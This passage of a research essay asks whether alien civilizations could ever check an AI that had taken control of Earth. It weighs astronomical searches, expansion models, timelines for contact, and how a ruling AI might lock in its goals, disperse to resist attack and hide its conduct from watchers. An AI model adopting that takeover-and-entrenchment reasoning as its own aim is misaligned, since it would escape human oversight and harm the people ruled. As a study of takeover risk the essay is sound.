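Here *p* is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is the value of the resources the backups would use. Since probes would take very little of an advanced civilization's resources, even a small risk should be enough to justify backups. The condition leaves out the danger that a backup becomes a rival, which could matter greatly to an AI that wants to remain in sole control. But Popov's explanation works only if nearly every AI stays at home, and their goals may differ.

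An AI that has taken control of Earth and begun to spread has already passed Garrett's filter. If the filter stops nearly everyone else, the AI has few rivals and will meet them late or never. The silence is also some evidence against a universe in which intelligent life is common and is usually replaced by an AI that expands visibly, though we can't tell from it which part of that combination is wrong.

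### Civilizations have spread unseen

The earliest meetings would be with civilizations that are already nearby. Explanations that assume such civilizations exist have to account for why they have left the Earth alone and why astronomers have not noticed them.

#### Quiet expansion

Ivliev argues that machines could spread using little energy and without rebuilding stars or galaxies. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar panels near Earth's orbit could collect in a day or two. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Most would be dormant archives and observatories that give off almost no heat.

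Ivliev thinks such machines would take so few resources and be so useful that any old civilization able to build them would have sent some, and that we should probably have found traces by now. He therefore does not conclude that the machines are here, and his "quiet expansion filter" is mainly a claim that no such civilization arose near enough to reach the Solar System.

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, reject Hart and Tipler's conclusion that humans are alone, on the grounds that there has hardly been any systematic search for probes. Erosion and plate tectonics would probably have erased any artefacts left on the Earth's surface more than four million years ago. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that probes 1 to 10 metres across could have escaped notice in the asteroid belt or other stable orbits.

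If quiet expansion is common, the dates from the grabby-aliens model do not apply, because they assume that the Earth lies outside the territory of every expanding civilization. A quiet civilization's territory could already include the Earth. An AI might then encounter that civilization's machines in the Solar System, long before building an interstellar probe. If the quiet civilization were in another galaxy, a meeting could still be billions of years away, but the AI would have little or no warning.

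#### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that old civilizations have claimed large regions and gone dormant. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. It would suit a civilization that wanted to do as much computing as possible, because erasing one bit of information costs at least

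*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a joule of energy will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. Sleepers might have reason to wake earlier, after about 270 billion years, when further cooling would no longer make their stored data more reliable.

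The aestivation hypothesis needs civilizations that arose long before humanity, spread widely, agreed on a plan, can defend what they hold, and are almost invisible while they sleep. It also has to explain why they let the stars burn. A civilization saving energy for later should want to stop anything that wastes it, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković accept this as their main prediction. Yet astronomers see stars throughout the sky radiating energy into empty space. The loss would matter less if the civilizations could eventually turn matter itself into energy, since fusing hydrogen releases less than 1% of the energy in its mass.

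Critics have also disputed the thermodynamics. The gain of 10³⁰ assumes that a computer has to release its disorder into the background radiation. It could instead use any sufficiently orderly physical system, and today's universe has many. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković themselves mention that a supply of aligned atomic spins could be used instead of energy to erase information. If enough of these resources are already available, a civilization can do much of its computing now and no longer has its main reason to sleep.

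If the hypothesis were right despite these problems, an AI from Earth would start inside another civilization's territory. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković say the sleepers would have to limit how far a young civilization could develop, or eventually bring it into their own system. The sleepers' defences might be designed to detect the kind of expansion an AI would attempt.

#### Zoos and hiding places

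According to the zoo hypothesis, aliens know about Earth and have set it aside as a kind of nature reserve. In the version Haqq-Misra and Baum describe, the aliens may be showing humans a false sky, and will reveal themselves when humanity crosses some technological threshold. The hypothesis may be impossible to test until someone travels between the stars. It also requires every civilization within reach to respect the reserve, or one of them to enforce it on the rest.

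In a more hostile version, civilizations hide because anyone who finds them might attack. Reiss and Feng (2025) suggest in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that civilizations have a motive to hide because very fast ships would be vulnerable and a dangerous rival could arise quickly. Hiding is easier for a civilization that stays small than for one that controls many stars.

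Both versions predict a meeting soon after an AI began to spread, because spreading would cross the threshold in one and reveal the AI's position in the other. A keeper able to stop the AI would be a full outside check on it. But there is no evidence that such a keeper exists, and the explanation fits almost any observation because the aliens could always be hiding.

### What searches exclude

Searches can test these explanations best where civilizations use a lot of energy. A civilization that surrounds a star with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere, has to radiate the energy away as heat after using it, so the star looks dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

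#### Whole galaxies

The search of 100,000 galaxies that Olson discusses used WISE, an infrared space telescope. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) found no galaxy in which technology could be converting more than 85% of the starlight into heat. They expected this limit to fall to 50% after a closer look at 50 unusually bright cases. The search could have missed a civilization using a third of its galaxy's light.

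Two searches from 2026 reach much lower levels. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) examined 19,617 nearby galaxies and concluded with 95% confidence that at most one in about 6,200 contains a civilization turning at least 21% of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way into heat at around room temperature. For a typical galaxy in their sample, the limit is about 2% to 3% of that light.

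Curtis and colleagues criticize these limits because they are based on the brightness of a standard galaxy instead of each galaxy's measured starlight. Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies whose infrared colours suggested a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, though a galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have similar colours. They acknowledge this but find that leaving those galaxies in barely changes the result.

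Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies but modelled each one in detail, using its brightness at up to 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the infrared. Dyson spheres would add as much energy to a galaxy's infrared glow as they removed from its starlight, whereas a feeding black hole would not. In tests with artificial signals added to the data, they could detect a civilization using 4% to 5% of the starlight in an old galaxy with little dust, but in a dusty spiral like the Milky Way, the civilization had to use about 20%. They could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without Dyson spheres. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have civilizations using a quarter of their starlight.

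Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search by Brian Lacki that reached much further out. He looked for galaxies enclosed so completely that they would glow only slightly warmer than the background radiation. He found none among about three million galaxies, out to 2.3 billion light-years for galaxies like the Milky Way. His result doesn't rule out galaxies that are only partly enclosed or whose collectors are warmer.

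Huang and colleagues examined only about one in a million of the number of galaxies within reach, which is 20 billion. Half of the galaxies they examined are within about 280 million light-years. Suppose that no expanding civilization had reached any galaxy within that distance when the light we now see left it. A frontier just outside that region, moving at half the speed of light, could since have come 140 million light-years closer. If an AI left Earth today at the same speed, the two would meet in about 140 million years at the earliest. If both moved at 10% of light speed, the earliest meeting would be about 1.3 billion years away, but at 90% it could be only 16 million years away. The searches therefore push back the earliest date for meeting slow civilizations that use a lot of energy, but they barely constrain when we could meet fast ones.

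They reveal even less about quiet civilizations. Curtis and colleagues cite an estimate by the astronomer Jason Wright that human solar panels in space produce about 40 megawatts of waste heat. If every star in a patch of sky had a civilization at that level, the combined heat would still be 10¹⁷ times too faint for their method to detect.

#### Single stars

The best-known recent candidates in the Milky Way come from Project Hephaistos, which searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024 it reported seven red dwarfs that were unexpectedly bright in the infrared, and it later added three more. The first seven appeared to give off 7% to 17% of their energy as excess infrared.

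WISE produces blurry images, so a distant dusty galaxy behind a star can look like heat from the star. High-resolution radio observations had already traced one candidate's infrared excess to a galaxy with an active black hole. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the infrared light was centred on the candidate stars. They found clear contamination in two more candidates and weaker signs in several others, but nothing obvious in candidates D and I.

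Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – IV*, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. Both galaxies are billions of light-years away and account for the extra infrared light, which settled the case of D. A Dyson sphere and its star would have appeared as a single point. Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos – III*, now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for all ten candidates.

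A confirmed Dyson sphere within 1,000 light-years would have greatly changed the forecast, because an AI travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach it in 10,000 years. The follow-up removes the best recent candidates, but the survey covered only about one in 60,000 of the Galaxy's stars and would have missed any civilization using just a small share of its star's light.

### How far the assumptions drive the answer

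So little of the sky has been searched that the answer depends mostly on starting assumptions. *Where is everybody?* (Claude, October 2026) measured how much they matter. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick commissioned the analysis from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which built a statistical model and carried out 22 studies of public data. Claude simulated two million universes with different values for the unknowns, then kept those that fit the timing of life on Earth, the absence of visible settlers, the lack of galaxies full of energy collectors, and 60 years of radio silence.

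The table shows the probabilities before and after this evidence, and what each explanation would mean for an AI that spread from Earth.

| Explanation | Before | After | What the AI would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else in the visible universe | 26% | 39% | Nobody |
| Others exist, but none in the Milky Way | 21% | 33% | Perhaps civilizations in other galaxies, much later |
| Others in the Milky Way never left home | 10% | 16% | Non-expanding civilizations, fairly soon |
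| Someone is on the way from another galaxy | 3% | 4% | An expanding civilization, before it reaches Earth |
| Someone is here but hard to spot | 3% | 4% | An expanding civilization, almost at once |
| Someone is here and hiding | 1% | 2% | An expanding civilization, almost at once |
| Someone has obviously settled the Galaxy | 36% | under 1% | Ruled out |

Claude's main estimate is a 73% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and that nobody is on the way. Before considering the evidence, it gave this a 47% chance and obvious settlement a 36% chance. Ruling out obvious settlement raises the 47% to about 73%, and the rest of the evidence changed the estimate very little.

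The 73% combines two situations with very different implications for a meeting. In slightly more than half of it, nobody else exists in the visible universe, and the AI would never meet anyone. In the rest, other galaxies have civilizations but none is heading this way, and the AI might reach some of them or meet others that start to expand later. Only about 11% of the total involves a civilization that has already spread and is either here or on its way.

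Other reasonable assumptions change the result a lot. When Claude varied them at random over 400 runs, the typical chance of being alone was 56%, and nine runs in ten fell between 26% and 78%. Under the assumptions behind well-known views in the debate, that chance ranged from 13% to 94%. For example, someone who is sure that life starts easily should mostly expect civilizations that never left home.

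The estimates depend most on how we reason from our own existence. The 73% chance of being alone comes from drawing no conclusion from it. Under the self-sampling assumption, with everyone in every civilization in the reference class, that chance drops to 54%, and the chance that others never left home rises from 16% to 45%. Under the self-indication assumption, the chance of being alone is below 1%.

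Claude's model gives a 15% starting chance to a barrier that stops every civilization from spreading between the stars, and the evidence cannot distinguish such a barrier from expansion that is merely very rare. If an AI from Earth began to spread between the stars, its success would rule the barrier out. Civilizations that never left home would then be a less likely explanation for the silence, while an empty universe and one with other expanding civilizations would both become more likely.

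## How soon another civilization could check a ruling AI

The meeting dates so far are for when two frontiers would touch, probably hundreds of millions of light-years from Earth. People living under the AI on Earth would notice nothing at that moment. To work out when another civilization could check the AI's power over them, it helps to separate four events: the AI sees the other civilization, a message from it arrives, the frontiers touch, and the other civilization's power reaches Earth. These events can be more than a billion years apart.

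### From first light to arrival

Suppose space were not expanding, and an AI from Earth and a rival civilization one billion light-years away set out at the same moment, each at half the speed of light. Their frontiers would meet halfway after 1 billion years. News of the meeting, traveling 500 million light-years at the speed of light, would reach Earth 1.5 billion years after they set out. If the rival continued through the AI's territory without being slowed, it would reach Earth after 2 billion years.

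Messages can arrive sooner. If the rival broadcast in every direction from the day it set out, its first message would reach Earth after 1 billion years, at the same time as the first light from its expansion. A reply to something the AI has done would take longer. The AI's expansion first becomes visible from the rival's frontier after 667 million years, when that frontier is 667 million light-years from Earth, so a reply sent from there would arrive after about 1.33 billion years. A question and answer between the two home worlds would take 2 billion years.

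The same calculation for faster civilizations gives these dates, in millions of years after both set out:

| Event | 50% of light speed | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's frontier sees the rival | 667 | 526 | 503 |
| The frontiers touch | 1,000 | 556 | 505 |
| Earth sees the rival and could receive a broadcast | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Earth could receive a reply | 1,333 | 1,053 | 1,005 |
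| News of the meeting reaches Earth | 1,500 | 1,056 | 1,005 |
| The rival reaches Earth, if nothing stops it | 2,000 | 1,111 | 1,010 |

If the frontiers move faster than half the speed of light, they touch before anyone on Earth can know that the rival exists. At 90% of light speed, Earth would find out 444 million years after they touch, and its orders would take another 500 million years to reach the border. The AI's outposts would have to handle the encounter themselves, using the instructions they had brought.

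The expansion of space delays all of this slightly. In the slowest case, the rival would arrive after about 2.15 billion years instead of 2 billion.

The warning that Earth gets is the gap between the rival's first light and its arrival:

warning time = distance × (1/*v* − 1/*c*)

A rival that starts a billion light-years away would reach the AI's home 1 billion years after becoming visible there if it expands at half the speed of light, 111 million years after at 90% and 10 million years after at 99%. The AI's frontier would have only 333 million, 29 million and 2.5 million years of warning at those speeds, because it is moving towards the rival. At 99%, help from a neighbouring bright galaxy, typically 13 million light-years away, could not arrive in time.

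The example also shows how to convert any meeting date into an arrival date at Earth. If both sides travel at the same speed, the rival needs as much model time to get from the meeting point to Earth as the AI needed for the opposite trip. In the grabby-aliens model with a power of 6, the median meeting under an empty sky comes after 3.2 billion years at half the speed of light. News of it would reach Earth at about 5 billion years, and an unopposed rival at about 7 billion. At almost the speed of light, the median meeting comes after 0.8 billion years, and both the news and the rival would arrive at about 1.6 billion.

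### Rivals too far away to meet

The expansion of space limits how far a civilization can ever travel. Two civilizations that start now can meet only if the distance between them is no more than twice that limit. A sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume, so any civilization the AI could meet must start within a region containing about eight times as many galaxies as the AI could reach alone.

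Based on Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts, an AI whose probes coast at half the speed of light could eventually meet rivals setting out today from 0.9 billion bright galaxies. At 99% of light speed, the number rises to 33 billion. For frontiers that refuel, the numbers are about 6 billion and 50 billion. If, on average, one bright galaxy in 50 billion sent out a rival today, even an AI with a refuelling frontier at 99% of light speed would have a 37% chance of never meeting one.

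The other events can also happen only if the rival is close enough. The next table shows the maximum distance, in billions of light-years, at which a rival that starts now can ever bring about each event. It assumes refuelling frontiers and Ord's figure of 16.5 billion years of remaining model time.

| Event | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontiers touch | 16.5 | 26.4 | 32.7 |
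| Earth sees the rival | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| News of the meeting reaches Earth | 11.0 | 14.7 | 16.4 |
| The rival could reach Earth | 8.3 | 13.2 | 16.3 |

An AI's outposts could meet a rival, and even fight it for billions of years, without anyone on Earth ever finding out. Seven eighths of the region from which a rival starting now could meet the AI's frontier is too far away for the rival ever to reach Earth.

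These limits are looser for rivals that started earlier, because they have already covered some of the distance. A head start of 5 billion years equals about 6 billion years of model time and increases the number of galaxies from which a meeting is possible by about 65%. Olson, in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers it unlikely that anyone could see a civilization more than about 8 billion light-years away, because the conditions for advanced life did not yet exist when light from farther away set out. The longest plausible head start is then about 8 billion years of model time. That would almost double the number of galaxies from which a rival could meet the AI and more than triple the number from which a rival could reach Earth. A rival that sets out 10 billion years from now could meet the AI from only about half as many galaxies as one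 that sets out today.

### How long an AI's rule could last

Another civilization can check a ruling AI only if the AI is still in charge when they meet. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, it will be feasible to build an institution that keeps pursuing the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

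The first part of their argument is that software can store goals without letting them decay. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, a majority of three copies goes wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. The same method works for computation. The hardware needed per operation grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a civilization that performs 10³⁶ operations instead of 10³⁰ needs only a fifth more redundancy. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be in different places, where one asteroid impact won't destroy them all.

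Error correction protects data, but an AI also has to learn, and learning could change what it wants. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several remedies. The institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI for each important decision, or brief many copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also regularly reset its working AIs to a tested state. If some argument reliably changed its AIs' goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it, even if this meant giving up on philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this part, but they think an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

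They assume that people have learned to give AI the goals they intend, and they explicitly leave aside what happens after an AI takeover. Their conclusion applies to a ruling AI only if that AI can give its own copies and successors the goals it intends. An AI that seized power through an accident of training might understand its own goals poorly, but it would have a strong motive to work on the problem and millions of years to do so before it reached another galaxy.

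A ruler does not need to solve every security problem at the start. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Because each period is twice as long as the last, 27 of them add up to more than a billion years. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each period has a 76% chance of surviving all 27, but this falls to 25% if its chance of surviving each period is 95%.

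If the yearly risk of the AI's rule ending stayed constant instead of falling, it would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion for the AI to have an even chance of lasting a billion years. No institution has been nearly that stable. Unless the AI is, its rule will probably end for internal reasons long before an alien frontier gets close.

*AGI and Lock-in* names aliens as the most likely thing to upset a stable institution's rule over billions of years. The institution could outnumber and watch everyone on its own planet, but aliens might already be stronger when it first met them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Cook's model and expect the first sighting of aliens to be billions of years away even on alien-friendly assumptions, so they see little threat to stability over the next few million years. If the institution controls the whole Local Group when all other galaxies go out of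 reach, about 150 billion years from now, it will never face outsiders again.

### Borders

The expansion models leave open whether civilizations fight after contact or settle on a border. Hanson and colleagues even allow that a civilization might trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and in effect destroy the universe. Olson makes the simplest assumption, that the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it without a fight.

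A border of this kind could deprive the AI of most of the volume it would otherwise have taken. Suppose the AI sets out when it first sees a rival, 3 billion light-years away, that appears to be just starting to expand. By then the rival has been spreading for 3 billion years of model time. Under Olson's formula, the AI would get 35% of the volume it could have taken alone if both expand at half the speed of light, 6% at 90% and 0.6% at 99%. Two such rivals in opposite directions would completely enclose the AI at any speed above about 29% of light speed, and two at right angles in the sky would do so above 76%.

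But a border limits only how much territory the AI rules, not how it treats anyone inside. A peaceful border 500 million light-years away would change nothing for people on Earth, so it isn't an outside check as defined here.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

A rival civilization could do more to check a ruling AI if it could conquer it. Rob Wiblin, host of a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents an argument, based on an essay by an AI researcher, that conquest would usually fail. In the scenario, two equally strong civilizations occupy neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, each with mature technology and the energy of all its stars. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

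A laser attack would arrive without warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. The attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but will almost always miss habitats that change course at random. Wiblin puts the power of such a weapon at 10³⁵ watts and the energy needed to blow the Earth apart at 10³² joules. He concludes that this would take a few microseconds, but his figures give about a millisecond.

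High-speed projectiles can steer towards moving targets, but they are slower than light. By the warning-time formula, one launched at 90% of light speed would give the defender up to 280,000 years' notice. The defender could make it miss with a small push, which takes far less energy than the launch did. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker, because they have to brake, which makes them conspicuous for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy that has its whole industry at hand.

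Wiblin concludes that a well-prepared civilization is very hard to dislodge and that most galaxies will stay with whoever settles them first. An online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds serious mistakes in the physics of the underlying essay. The worst is an error of ten orders of magnitude in how laser beams spread. The main conclusion may still hold, according to the critique.

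Correcting that mistake helps the defender. To keep an infrared beam no wider than the Earth over 2.5 million light-years, the attacker needs an emitter nearly 2 million kilometres across, about five times the distance to the Moon. From a border 500 million light-years away, the emitter would have to be about two and a half times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The attacker would also be aiming with information that was a billion years old by the time the beam arrived. In that time the Sun circles the Galaxy about four times, and small errors in its predicted path would grow much larger than the beam.

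The assumption of equal strength is easier to dispute. In a static universe, a civilization that has been expanding for twice as long as its rival holds eight times as many galaxies, and a long head start could make that thousands of times as many. Nobody knows whether defence takes few enough resources to make up for the difference. The AI's newest outposts would also be much weaker than a mature galaxy, but this probably matters only briefly. Filling a galaxy could take as little as a few million years, while the trip from one bright galaxy to the next takes about 16 million years at 80% of light speed, so a rival would seldom arrive to find a galaxy half settled. The whole case also assumes known physics, so a weapon like the vacuum collapse that Hanson and colleagues mention would overturn it.

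The recommended defence is to scatter everything across billions of habitats in random motion, so that an enemy has no centre to hit. This conflicts with a ruling AI's desire for fast, tightly connected thinking and close control of its parts. The AI could stay concentrated and vulnerable, or spread out and depend on thousands of distant copies continuing to agree.

Even a rival that could defeat the ruling AI would be slow to reach Earth. Suppose the frontiers touch 500 million light-years from Earth, as in the first example, and resistance cuts the rival's advance from half the speed of light to a twentieth of it. Allowing for the expansion of the universe, the rival would reach Earth about 19 billion years from now, long after the Sun had died. Conquest might not help anyone, since the winner could easily be another AI that cares no more about humans than the first.

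### Negotiation

A rival that can't conquer a ruling AI may still be able to bargain with it. Wiblin points out that a civilization that objects to something its neighbour does could probably get its way with fewer resources by negotiation or trade than by war. Bargaining seems the most plausible way for a distant rival to check the AI, because an agreement could cover how the AI behaves inside its own territory.

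Such an agreement needs a way to make both sides keep it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes treaties of this kind between countries on Earth. Such treaties would work only if each side could inspect the other's military and police AIs well enough to be sure they would obey the treaty. An AI that lets an alien civilization inspect its armed forces takes a big risk, although two civilizations with millions of years to prepare might find a way to do this safely.

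The talks would be slow, but outposts could hold them faster than the home worlds could. A question and its answer would take about 26 million years between outposts in neighbouring bright galaxies, and about 200,000 years between outposts at opposite ends of a galaxy like the Milky Way. It would be harder to get Earth to honour a deal that its outposts had made hundreds of millions of years earlier. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that colonies carry fixed procedures for settling differences if they meet again, and similar procedures might make such deals binding.

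The rival would also have to want something that helps the AI's subjects. A rival that wanted only galaxies would bargain over those, but one that cared about the welfare of minds anywhere might demand better treatment for humans, or for whatever minds the AI had created. The expansion models don't estimate how often rivals would have such values. The rival would also need something to offer or withhold that mattered to the AI, such as territory or peace along the border.

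Expecting to meet another civilization might influence how the AI behaves. Light from the Earth carries a record of what happens here, and a rival with large enough telescopes could examine part of it. An AI that expected to negotiate with such a rival some day might want the record to show that it had behaved well. This is a weak reason to expect good behaviour, since the AI could hide most of what it did and might reasonably conclude that nobody else was out there.

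### Watchers already nearby

An outside check within the next few thousand years would have to come from a civilization that is already close to Earth and hidden. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) discusses this among many possible forms of contact. It notes that, under the zoo hypothesis, the aliens might be waiting for humans to send deliberate messages to the stars, discover how to travel at light speed, or unite politically. They might also be watching whether humanity learns to live sustainably before it can leave the Solar System. An AI that started building starships might trigger a response.

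Watchers in the asteroid belt could respond to an AI takeover within hours or days. Watchers 100 light-years away would see it after 100 years and, if their ships travelled at half the speed of light, arrive 200 years after that. At the same speed, watchers 25,000 light-years away would arrive 75,000 years after the takeover, still far sooner than any meeting between civilizations from different galaxies.

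Aliens watching the Solar System would probably be strong enough to check a ruling AI. Baum and colleagues argue that any aliens humans meet are almost certain to be more advanced, because humans have had radio for only about a century. Much the same would be true of aliens meeting a newly dominant AI. The AI would also be easy to attack at first, while its industry was still concentrated on a planet with a predictable orbit. Wiblin thinks people could have backups in scattered orbits around the Solar System within 1,000 years, and an AI could presumably do it faster, so it would be harder to attack if the watchers waited a few centuries.

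Aliens who discovered a ruling AI would not necessarily help humans. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish aliens from universalist ones, who give the same weight to life or happiness wherever it occurs. Universalists might protect humans from an AI. But if the AI had experiences, they would have to count those too, and they might decide that it was making better use of the Solar System. Baum and colleagues' list of ways contact could do harm includes attacks by universalists who want to use humans' resources more efficiently and by aliens who see humans as a threat. Aliens who objected to an expanding AI might also destroy the Earth along with it.

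Baum and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. The simulation study that Claude ran in October 2026 gave a probability of about 6% that a civilization is already here, either hiding or hard to spot. If half of such civilizations would intervene against an expanding AI, which is only a guess, the chance of an early check would be about 3%. The grabby-aliens model gives less reason to expect independent neighbours. It predicts even one quiet civilization now active in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10 million quiet civilizations for each grabby one.

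Wiblin thinks the absence of any attack on the Earth is good evidence that no hostile galaxy-wide civilization is nearby. If an attack were equally likely in any year, a billion years without one would suggest roughly a one-in-a-million chance of an attack in the next thousand years. But people can look back only from planets that nobody has destroyed, so a quiet past is weaker evidence than it seems. More importantly for a ruling AI, watchers that act only when something starts to leave the Solar System would have had no reason to act before now.
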